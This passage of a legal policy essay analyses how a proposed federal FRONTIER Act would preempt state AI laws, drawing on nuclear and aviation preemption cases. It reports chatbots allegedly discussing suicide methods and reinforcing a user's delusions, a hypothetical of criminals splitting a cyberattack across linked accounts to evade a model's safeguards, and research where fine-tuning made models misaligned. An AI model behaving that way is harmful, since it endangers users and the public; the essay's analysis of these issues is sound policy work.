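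- In *Gilstrap v. United Air Lines* (2013), a passenger who had trouble walking said that staff had failed to give her the wheelchair help she requested. Detailed federal rules covered that help, so they set the standard of care, but she could still seek damages under state law.

This approach leaves state law in place wherever the federal government has not written detailed rules. Its weakness is that a company may not know whether the rules on a subject are detailed enough until a court decides.

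### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The Supreme Court's latest major decision on injury suits favors companies. John Durnell won $1.25 million from a Missouri jury after arguing that Monsanto should have warned that its weedkiller Roundup could cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On June 25, 2026, the Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that this clause blocked Durnell's claim because the claim would have required Monsanto to add a warning (Holland & Knight, 2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch.

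The decision does not affect *Silkwood* or the aviation cases, since they did not depend on a clause of this kind. It matters more for new statutes with an express preemption clause. The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to other products with similar clauses, including cosmetics and nonprescription drugs. If Congress bars state "requirements" on AI developers, courts will probably assume that the word includes jury verdicts unless the statute indicates otherwise.

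### The suits over chatbots

People are already suing AI developers under state injury law. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that its app was not a product. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that its output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

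The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and evaded its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her.

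State attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI had added parental controls to ChatGPT in 2025, after the Raines sued.

These suits concern harm to one person or a few people at a time, so a federal law on catastrophic risk should leave them to the states. But many of them challenge how a company trained and tested its model. Under the White House framework, a developer sued by the Adams estate could argue that states may not regulate AI development or penalize developers for other people's crimes, although the framework does not specify whether either rule applies to private suits.

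### What the FRONTIER Act saves

The July House text of the FRONTIER Act does not mention injury suits against developers, but its preemption clause covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on developers in the three closed subjects. After *Durnell*, "other requirement" could include a jury verdict. A claim that a model was unsafe by design would usually fall outside those subjects, but a claim that the developer should have warned people about a catastrophic danger might fall inside, because the bill puts the disclosure of such risks, including to the public, under federal control.

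The bill's exception for generally applicable law should protect most of these claims, since negligence law does not target AI developers. A plaintiff could also argue that a duty of reasonable care is centuries old, so it is not "new". But the exception begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to the section on state law. A developer could argue that the bill's other sections, with their federal frameworks, verifiers and emergency orders, show that Congress meant to occupy the field of catastrophic AI safety. *Burbank* and *Abdullah* would support that argument. The June draft had expressly kept common-law remedies. Congress could restore that language and change "Nothing in this section" to "Nothing in this Act".

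The bill has much more to say about suits against licensed verifiers, which it shields from almost all claims over a catastrophe. The one exception lets people who suffer serious physical injury, or the families of those who die, bring a federal claim for willful misconduct. The definition comes from a statute that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, and it requires an intentional wrong. The plaintiff also faces several other obstacles:

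- The evidence has to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases.
- A verifier that acted in line with its duties under the bill and the government's rules and recommendations automatically wins.
- The plaintiff cannot demand documents or testimony until the verifier has had a chance to ask for dismissal and the court has ruled on any such request.
- Nobody can recover for damage to property alone, even if it exceeds $1 billion.

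As in the Price-Anderson Act, a federal court would hear the claim but decide it using state law. Price-Anderson uses the law of the state where the nuclear incident happened, while the FRONTIER Act starts with the state where the verifier's misconduct occurred. A family in Ohio might therefore depend on California law if the verifier did its work there. Price-Anderson excludes only state law that is inconsistent with its own liability section. The FRONTIER Act closes that gap, which the sisters in Missouri relied on, by excluding state law that is inconsistent with any federal law.

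Some protection for verifiers makes sense, because few organizations would assess a frontier model if one mistake could ruin them. But the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers immunity without creating a fund for victims, and leaves victims to sue the developer. Price-Anderson paired the nuclear industry's limited liability with a victims' fund.

### A cyberattack on a hospital group

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into the computers of a Missouri hospital group. They evade the model's safeguards by opening many accounts and dividing the attack into requests that look harmless. Three patients die, and the hospitals lose $200 million. The families and the hospitals sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it should have looked for linked accounts. The developer had followed its published framework and passed its yearly audit. But two months earlier, its verifier had recommended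 monitoring for linked accounts, and the developer had replied that it would consider the idea.

If the court treated AI as the Eighth Circuit treated nuclear waste, a jury would decide what a reasonable developer would have done. The audit would help the developer but not decide the case, and the verifier's recommendation would be strong evidence against the developer. The developer could still argue that the criminals were the real cause, or that the hospitals had neglected their own security. Many states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could weaken the hospitals' claims more than the families'. Another state's jury might reach a different verdict on the same facts, so the developer would have to plan for the strictest jury it was likely to face.

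A court that followed *Abdullah* would ask only whether the developer had broken a federal rule. The FRONTIER Act would not require the developer to follow its verifier's recommendation, so the families would probably lose unless the regulator's rules required the monitoring. In an aviation case, they could have relied on the rule against careless operation, but the bill has no such general duty for developers. Its test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks comes closest, but the bill addresses that test to verifiers. The families' best reply would be that the federal standard does not cover this attack, because three deaths and $200 million are far below the bill's thresholds.

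The Ninth Circuit's approach would depend on whether federal rules covered account monitoring in detail. If the Under Secretary's regulations required developers to have some plan against misuse and left the rest to them, Missouri's negligence law would apply. If the regulations specified which patterns of accounts to look for and how quickly to respond, the developer would have to meet only that standard, and state law would still govern damages.

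This last approach suits a split best, because federal law displaces state law only where a federal regulator has decided how much care is enough. Congress could make it more predictable by making compliance with a specific federal rule a defense only to claims about the same safeguard. Congress would also have to consider whether victims could collect, because the bill does not require any developer to carry insurance. A smaller company could lose a suit like this one and go bankrupt before paying the families.

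## Where the line would fall for actual state AI laws

The FRONTIER Act contains neither a purpose test nor an effects test for state law. Section 9 of the July text in the U.S. House bars states and cities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The drafters knew about both tests, since section 8, which limits how federal officials can stop a model, covers any federal action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting one.

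A court would apply section 9 in two steps. It would first ask whether a state law puts a new substantive obligation on a developer in one of the three listed subjects. If so, it would ask whether the law fits one of four reservations, which cover generally applicable law, rules on deployers and users, the protection of minors, and a state's own purchases and use of AI. A law outside the three subjects can stand even if it fits no reservation, because the reservations do not themselves prohibit anything.

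The House sent the bill to its energy and science committees on July 23. Trahan's November revision would let states keep stronger standards, which would make some, but not all, disputes about the July wording less important.

### What makes an obligation "new"?

A court would probably find that section 9 applies to SB 53, even though SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Section 9 bars states from enforcing the laws it covers as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress meant to include existing laws, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53 as a target. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new and that section 9 stops only later laws, and some judges give little weight to explanations outside the statute.

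California could argue more persuasively that a duty is not new if federal law already imposes it. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court held that states could enforce pesticide labeling duties that were equivalent to the federal ones. Under that reasoning, California could keep fining developers for failing to publish a framework, as long as it demanded nothing beyond the federal rules. Developers would reply that the bill already lets state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, so Congress had no reason to keep parallel state ones. California's argument would also be weaker in the first year after enactment, because the federal framework duty would not have started and SB 53's duty would have no federal equivalent.

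The word "substantive" is also unclear. The ownership statement that New York requires from large developers contains no information about catastrophic risk, and the state could call it a formality. But the auditing subject includes any requirement that a developer obtain "registration" or "other approval" in connection with training or release, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. New York's filing supports a law on reducing that risk, so the filing requirement would probably be preempted.

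### Could a state ban a dangerous model?

Suppose California forbade developers to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths, as the mid-2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have done. The literal text of section 9 would not cover this ban, because the ban would not require a developer to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. Texas already has a narrower ban of this type. Since January 2026, it has forbidden people to develop or deploy an AI system with the aim of inciting suicide, violence or crime.

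Section 8 supports the literal reading because its exclusive procedure for emergency orders binds federal officials but doesn't mention state ones. Congress would have considered who else might try to stop a model and excluded only federal officials.

A developer would have two main answers. The first relies on the auditing subject, which covers any "assessment" of catastrophic risk by someone other than the developer. The second is that section 9 bars approval requirements, and the ban would work as one if California tested models and released a list of those it approved. If California instead sued only after a model's release, this second argument would be weaker, because nobody would have needed approval.

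The more serious answer is conflict preemption. The Commerce Secretary's orders would be temporary and limited to imminent risks, so a permanent state ban could interfere with the federal plan, as a state airbag requirement did in *Geier*. The argument would be strongest if the Secretary had examined a model and lifted an order against it. If the Secretary had done nothing, California could cite *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boat engines did not stop a victim's family from suing.

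The wording favors the state, but the result would be odd. California could keep a model off the market but could not make its developer publish a test result. Nuclear law similarly let California refuse new reactors but not regulate how companies built them. A developer would call this absurd and ask the court to read section 9 more broadly. California would answer that Congress chose to list subjects and can add another.

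### Companies below the federal thresholds

The three subjects refer to "an AI model", while the bill's federal duties refer to a frontier model. Section 9 also has its own definition of a developer, which includes anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, even for internal use. It sets no threshold for computing power, revenue or spending. A state might therefore be unable to require a report on the catastrophic risks of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold, even though federal law would require nothing of its developer.

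The bill's definition of catastrophic risk supports the opposite reading because it covers only risks from a "frontier developer's" work on a "frontier model". A smaller model can't pose a catastrophic risk under that definition, however dangerous it is, so a state-required report on its dangers would fall outside the transparency subject. Courts normally give a defined term the same meaning throughout a statute, which makes this the better reading for transparency and auditing. The incident-reporting subject uses the undefined phrase "catastrophic harm" instead, so states would have a weaker argument there.

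The gap is easier to see for a company that has trained a frontier model but falls below the federal size thresholds. For example, a carmaker with $20 billion in yearly revenue might have spent $600 million on AI development over three years, most of it on one frontier model. California would treat the carmaker as a large developer because its revenue exceeds $500 million, and would require it to publish a safety framework. The federal bill would not require a framework or an audit, because the carmaker has spent less than $1 billion on AI development, and Section 9 would stop California from requiring either. The carmaker would still have to publish a report when it deployed a new model and tell the federal regulator about serious incidents.

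### Incident reports unrelated to catastrophe

Every clause of the transparency and auditing subjects mentions catastrophic risk. The incident-reporting subject opens more broadly, with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and one of its examples is a "material failure of a safety mitigation". Read literally, it could cover a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide or a self-driving car hitting a cyclist. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles. The bill borrows a federal definition of AI broad enough to include the cars' software, so such a company could claim to be an AI developer reporting a safety incident.

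States can answer that the subject's heading limits it to "Frontier AI". The next clause covers "other events" that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm, and "other" implies that the incidents already listed also relate to such harm. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the words around it. The states would probably win, but a company facing a fine for a late collision report would have little to lose by making the literal argument.

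### Different limits for deployers and minors

The reservation for deployers and users applies only if a state puts no substantive obligations on developers. The reservation for minors has no such condition. A state could therefore use it to make a developer retrain a chatbot for children's safety, but could not use the reservation for deployers and users to require the same retraining for adults.

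The condition will often make no difference, because most rules for adults fall outside the three subjects and need no reservation. Developers would probably argue that it implies a wider rule that states may not impose any duty on training. But that reading treats a limit on an exception as a prohibition. It would also make the list of three subjects nearly pointless, since the prohibition would cover far more than the list.

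The distinction between developers and deployers is little help with the best-known chatbots, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic both develop and deploy them. Section 9 excludes a company from its definition of a developer only if it is "solely a deployer". A state law that regulates chatbot operators therefore also regulates developers when it applies to these products.

A state could also try to use the reservation for minors to regulate catastrophic risk. It could require developers to publish their biological weapons tests and call the law a child safety measure, on the grounds that a pandemic would kill children too. A court would probably reject this argument, because the reservation covers laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors", and its examples include sexually explicit content, self-harm, age verification and parental controls.

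### Frontier transparency

The six state and local measures below show how these readings would work in practice. Comparing section 9 with the nuclear tests requires assuming that Congress had reserved catastrophic AI safety to the federal government in general terms. The result under the purpose test then depends on whether the state aimed at catastrophic risk, and the result under the effects test depends on whether its law directly and substantially affects developers' decisions about that risk.

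California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework. This requirement would fail under all three approaches, unless a court accepted the argument that parallel duties are not new. The law is explicitly about catastrophic risk, and it affects safety decisions because developers must follow the frameworks they publish.

AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, would be more likely to survive. Trahan's office expected the June draft to preempt it, but the July bill covers information about training only if its disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A state could try to exploit that difference by asking developers whether their training data includes detailed research on pathogens and describing the answer as consumer information. The state would probably lose, because a court applying section 9 would consider what the disclosure relates to, though the description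 might work under a test based on the law's purpose.

States could also encourage outside audits without requiring them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Virginia enacted a law in 2026 to study independent verification organizations, after dropping language that would have licensed them. Section 9 bars obligations on developers, but if Virginia licensed verifiers and gave developers who hired one an advantage in lawsuits, it would arguably impose no obligation.

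### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate when such an employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern.

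Section 9 covers disclosures and reports "by a developer". An employee who calls the attorney general is not the developer, and may be acting against the developer's wishes, so the ban on retaliation should stand. The monthly updates are more likely to be preempted, because each one discloses to another "person" how the developer is managing a catastrophic risk, which closely matches the wording of the transparency subject. California could reply that an internal message to an employee is a workplace procedure and that Congress had public reports in mind.

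A court applying the purpose test from the nuclear cases would probably strike down this law, because California wrote it to reduce catastrophic risk. The ban on retaliation would probably survive an effects test, since the Supreme Court found in *English* that a nuclear worker's retaliation suit affected safety decisions too indirectly to be preempted. In response, a developer would cite *Ventress*, in which an airline worker's claim failed because a court would have had to judge federal safety standards. An AI researcher's claim might require a similar judgment about whether a model was dangerous.

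A state could avoid most of this with a whistleblower law that doesn't mention AI. New York's general whistleblower law protects employees in any industry who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Section 9 leaves generally applicable laws to the states, and such a statute would also pass a purpose test. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the general law covers researchers who work in the state.

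### Companion chatbots and minors

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs over many conversations. An operator must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

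- disclose that the user is talking to AI;
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use.

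The duties about minors fit the reservation for minors exactly. The suicide protocol protects users of every age, but it needs no reservation because it doesn't require a public disclosure about catastrophic risk, an audit or an incident report. The yearly report to the state is more open to a preemption challenge, because a developer that runs its own chatbot could argue that it is a report of "safety incidents". The reservation for minors would not save the part about adults. California would answer that one person's suicide is outside the subject of catastrophic harm, which is the better reading.

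SB 243 also shows how a law about using a model can affect how the model is trained. An operator can add break reminders without changing the model. It can screen for explicit content with a separate filter, but training the model to refuse may work better. The link to training is stronger in Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which Bullock describes as one of several state chatbot laws that address operators but that a company could realistically satisfy only through training or fine-tuning. California's legislature went further in 2025 with AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. A company would have needed extensive tests before release to know whether it complied, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

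Any of these laws would pass a purpose test, but they might fail an effects test. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a new report after a "substantial modification" to a frontier model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. If a state child safety law led to such a change, the developer could argue that the law had directly affected its decisions about catastrophic risk. Judge Karas did not require Holtec to show that New York's discharge ban made anyone less safe, and a court that followed him might not require an AI developer to show that about a state AI law.

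The developer could even help create the effect by retraining the model when a filter would have been enough to comply, then pointing to the retraining as evidence that the state regulates training. Bullock's reading of the June draft would partly prevent this, because he expected courts to strike down a deployment law only if its main function was to regulate development or if companies could not realistically comply without changing how they develop models.

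### Hiring audits and Colorado's AI law

New York City forbids employers to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool scores or selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Section 9 applies to cities as well as states, but the only audits it covers are those related to catastrophic risk, so the law would stand. It would also pass a purpose test. The audit might lead a software company to adjust its tool, but that would rarely affect a decision about catastrophic risk.

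In 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with SB 189. From January 1, 2027, the new law will require companies that use automated technology in decisions about areas such as jobs, housing and credit to notify the people affected, explain unfavorable decisions and offer human review. Developers will have to give these companies documentation of their systems' intended uses and limitations.

The documentation duty shows how much the sponsors changed their proposal between June and July. Bullock expected the June draft to preempt SB 189, but the July bill would not, because a document about a lending tool's limitations has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. For the same reason, the law should pass both nuclear tests.

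The White House framework would put both laws at greater risk because such laws may not be "generally applicable", a doubt Just Security raised. Section 9 uses the same term in a reservation, but a hiring audit doesn't need that reservation.

### Data centers

A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, regulates the electricity that data centers use. It applies to any new customer that needs at least 75 megawatts, whether the customer trains AI models, mines bitcoin or makes steel. Customers that connect after 2025 must generally have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The law does not address catastrophic AI risk, and it would stand under section 9 and a purpose test. It would probably also pass an effects test, because interrupting a training run delays a model without changing how safe it is.

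A state that wanted to slow AI development could go further and refuse all large data centers, citing electricity prices or water supplies. California used an economic argument in this way to keep out nuclear plants. Section 9 would not stop the state, because none of the subjects it lists includes power, water or land. A purpose test would not stop it either, unless legislators publicly said they wanted to prevent dangerous models.

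An effects test might preempt state limits on electricity for AI developers. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit held in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* that a federal law on the energy use of appliances preempted a city ban on gas pipes in new buildings. The ban didn't mention stoves, but nobody could use a gas stove without a pipe. A developer could similarly argue that federal law preempts a limit on electricity, because nobody can train a frontier model without it.

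But a power limit is a crude way to control frontier models. An Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 of them. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would need about 45 megawatts, well below the Texas threshold. Newer chips would need less power for the same run. A limit low enough to prevent such a run would also restrict many ordinary data centers.

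A developer can also avoid one state's data-center limits by training elsewhere. California's ban on new nuclear plants kept the technology from expanding there because a plant has to be fairly near its customers, but a model trained in Texas can serve Californians. Data-center limits would give a state real control over frontier AI only if many states adopted them together.

### State purchasing

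A 2023 Connecticut law required the state's Office of Policy and Management to write policies for how state government buys and uses AI systems, including protections against unlawful discrimination. Since February 2024, state agencies may not put a system into use without following those policies. Section 9 reserves to the states laws on what "State governments" buy and use, and Connecticut's law would also pass the other tests.

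The result is less certain when a state uses its contracts to change how a company treats everyone else. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this was regulation and that federal law preempted it. But in *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labor agreement on its own construction project, because a private owner might have done the same.

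California could exploit the reservation by refusing to buy any model whose developer did not publish a framework and pass a yearly state audit, the same duties section 9 would otherwise stop the state from imposing. The reservation has no exception for such conditions, so the text favors California. The developer would cite *Gould* and argue for implied preemption, since the reservation limits only section 9. That argument would be weaker if California applied these conditions only to models it planned to use.

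The reservation mentions purchases by state governments but not by cities and other local governments. A school district that asked a chatbot company for an independent safety audit might have to argue that it counts as part of the state, or that a buyer's contract terms are not a "requirement".

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Section 9, July text | Purpose test | Effects test |
|---|---|---|---|
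| California SB 53: published safety framework | Barred, unless courts allow parallel duties | Fails | Fails |
| California SB 53: whistleblower protection | Retaliation ban stands; monthly updates doubtful | Probably fails | Retaliation ban probably stands |
| California SB 243: companion chatbots | Stands, with some doubt about yearly reports on adults | Stands | Doubtful if it requires retraining |
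| New York City hiring audits; Colorado SB 189 | Stand | Stand | Probably stand |
| Texas SB 6: power for data centers | Stands | Stands | Probably stands; a ban on large data centers might not |
| Connecticut's rules on state AI systems | Stand | Stand | Probably stand |

The purpose and effects tests give the most different results for whistleblower and chatbot laws. A purpose test puts the whistleblower law at risk, though that law barely affects how developers build models, and protects a chatbot law that might affect model development a great deal. An effects test roughly reverses those results. Section 9 would probably preserve the main parts of both laws, because Congress listed neither subject.

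States and companies would adopt different strategies under each approach. Under a purpose test, a state would avoid mentioning catastrophic risk in its legislative record. Under an effects test, a company would emphasize how much work each state law created for its safety staff. Under section 9, states would choose forms of regulation that the list omits, such as bans or purchasing conditions, while companies would try to describe ordinary state paperwork as disclosure or incident reporting. Disputes under section 9 are easier for a court to resolve because the judge can start from what the state law requires.

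### One model, two kinds of risk

Nuclear law could often separate a state's concerns from the federal government's. A state utility commission could refuse to let a company raise its prices without changing the design of its reactor, and Virginia could ban uranium mining without regulating milling, which is a different activity. State and federal concerns are harder to separate in AI. The same model can answer a teenager's question about self-harm and a terrorist's question about a virus. The developer may teach the model to refuse both in a single round of training, test both refusals before release, and use the same monitoring to catch people who try to get around them.

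Training a model for one purpose can also change its other behavior. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and it began to follow many kinds of harmful instructions. Even harmless training data weakened its safeguards somewhat. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. It then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code.

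These experiments used older models, and neither involved training for child safety, so they do not show that a state chatbot law would make a biological attack more likely. Still, their results make it reasonable for a developer to retest a model for catastrophic risks after changing it to comply with a state law. Such changes may also reduce those risks, since a model that is harder to trick into discussing suicide methods with a child may be harder to trick in general.

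The best reply is that most state laws regulate only how AI is used, and companies can obey them without changing a model's weights. An employer can commission a bias audit, a political campaign can label a deepfake, and a doctor can tell patients that a chatbot wrote a message. Even chatbot companies can put many protections outside the model, including age checks, parental controls and filters that examine its answers. Developers also use separate filters for questions about biological weapons, so safeguards against catastrophic risks can be partly independent of safeguards against other harms.

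That reply is right about the number of laws, and it is a good reason to reject the White House's proposal to take all of AI development away from the states. It works less well for the harms behind the most serious lawsuits. Just Security argues that many AI harms begin with choices made during development, and that a state allowed to regulate only use would have to treat symptoms instead of causes. If a chatbot tends to agree with a user's delusions because of how its developer trained it, a reminder to take a break won't fix the problem.

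### Changes that would prevent disputes

Congress could settle several of the disputes over section 9 with a few words each:

- Adding "whether enacted before or after this Act" would end the argument that existing state laws are not new. Congress would also need to specify whether states may enforce duties identical to the federal ones.
- Limiting each subject to companies that have the matching federal duty would prevent a developer from escaping both governments. California could then keep its framework requirement for the carmaker.
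- Adding "catastrophic" before "safety or security incidents" would protect state reports on suicides and car crashes.
- Adding whistleblower protection, data-center rules and local government purchasing to the reserved areas would remove most of the doubt about them.

Before anyone can draft language on the ban on releasing a dangerous model, Congress has to decide whether states may stop a model. If Congress wants only federal officials to have that power, it should add release and shutdown orders to the list of closed subjects. If it wants states to keep the power as a backup, it should reserve the power explicitly and provide that a federal decision to leave a model available does not override it. Leaving section 9 as it stands would let a court make the choice, probably in an emergency.

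State chatbot laws that require retraining would be hard to classify however Congress worded the federal law, because retraining could occasionally weaken a safeguard against catastrophe. Congress could handle such conflicts case by case, keeping state child safety laws in force unless a developer showed, with test results, that it could not comply without weakening a specific federal safeguard. The state would then lose only the part of its law that caused the conflict.

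## What states can do when the federal regulator is weak or absent

A federal law that bars states from regulating a subject protects the public only if a federal regulator regulates it instead. The federal nuclear regulator has long had the staff, money and legal powers to do its job. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from regulating three subjects before the new AI regulator existed.

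### The two regulators' powers

A commercial nuclear reactor in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate, and NRC inspectors work at each plant once it opens. In March 1987, the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. It ordered the plant to shut down, although there had been no accident, and the reactors stayed off for about two years.

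The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, but no developer would need a license. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous. If a developer's staff stopped monitoring for misuse, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only if the Secretary determined that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the attorney general would have to ask a court to make the developer follow its own framework.

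| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | License for each reactor | None, but large developers must register |
| Inspection | Two NRC inspectors at each plant | Private auditors and licensed verifiers |
| Power to stop operation | Can suspend a license over safety violations | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Leadership | Five commissioners, confirmed by the Senate | An Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary |
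| Money | Roughly $950 million a year, mostly from fees | No funding authorized; a fee covers the cost of registration |

The bill relies on private verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment and see the unredacted reports, but the bill gives government staff no right to inspect a developer's systems directly. Relying on verifiers would let a small office oversee large companies, but an office without technical staff would find it hard to tell a careful verifier from a lenient one.

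### Is the NRC too slow?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued no construction permits for new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for NRC approval. Critics see this as evidence that a regulator will block useful technology when it is blamed for accidents but not for delays. But high costs and slow growth in electricity demand also deterred buyers, and for most of those years nobody applied to build a plant.

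Delay would matter more in AI than in nuclear power, because a reactor runs for decades while developers replace their models within months. A review as long as the NRC's could take longer than the model stays in use. This is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act to let developers release models without a license, but the regulator would then often learn of a problem after release.

Congress tried to protect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from political pressure. Commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the law allows a president to remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review. In May, Executive Order 14300 set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and required the agency to reconsider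 its rule that radiation exposure must be as low as reasonably achievable. In June, Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he was removed without cause.

Faster decisions may well be an improvement, but if the NRC relaxes its radiation limits too far, states cannot keep the old limits for reactors, because federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety even if the regulator does its job badly. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have even less protection from politics, with no fixed term, and could be removed for any reason. The Commerce Secretary would have to consult this official before issuing an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

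### The nuclear waste repository

The federal government's worst failure in nuclear policy is its handling of waste. Under a 1982 law, utilities paid a fee on nuclear electricity, and the government promised to start collecting their spent fuel by January 31, 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a permanent repository. Nevada opposed it for decades, the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding it. The fuel is still at plants around the country, and the government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for breaking its promise.

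The lack of a federal nuclear waste repository has kept state reactor bans in force. California's ban lasts until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste, and Maine, Connecticut and Oregon passed similar conditions. A working repository would have met these conditions. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia repealed or loosened their own conditions between 2016 and 2022 because their legislatures decided to stop waiting for a repository.

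A state could write an AI law in the same way. For example, it could forbid water utilities to let AI agents control their pumps until a federal agency had published a security test for such agents. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would allow this law because it would regulate users and fall outside the three closed subjects. The federal government could end the ban by publishing a test, but if it didn't, the ban might continue for decades after the utilities had found another way to make agents safe.

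### When an agency decides not to regulate

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a boat engine without a propeller guard. The decision depended on why the Coast Guard had not required guards. The agency had studied them and decided in 1990 that the accident data did not support a rule.

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a unanimous Court, distinguished this from a decision that boats should not have guards. An agency's decision that nobody should regulate something can displace state law if Congress has given the agency the power to make that choice for the whole country.

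Federal agencies have tried to use their power to block state rules while declining to issue their own. In 2019, the Federal Railroad Administration dropped a proposal to require at least two crew members on most trains and announced that states could not require them either. The Ninth Circuit set the decision aside in 2021, partly because the agency had not given the public proper notice.

A Commerce Department that wanted little AI regulation would not need to go that far in the three subjects that section 9 closes to the states. States would lose authority over those subjects when the bill became law, whatever the department did next. *Sprietsma* would help states mainly in other subjects, for example when an injured person sued over the lack of a safeguard that the Under Secretary had considered but never required.

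### How the federal government handled frontier AI in 2026

The federal government was largely unprepared when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

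On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most advanced models. It directs the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to decide which models the process covers. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. Participation is voluntary, and Just Security points out that the order creates no licensing requirement and cites no statute that would allow one.

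Ten days later, the Commerce Department's export-control action forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the apparent cause was that Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards. The government had not relied on a formal test or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous.

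On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the arrangement as "voluntary" in name only. Just Security expected courts to block any compulsory licensing without a statutory basis, but courts can act only if someone sues, and a company may prefer to cooperate.

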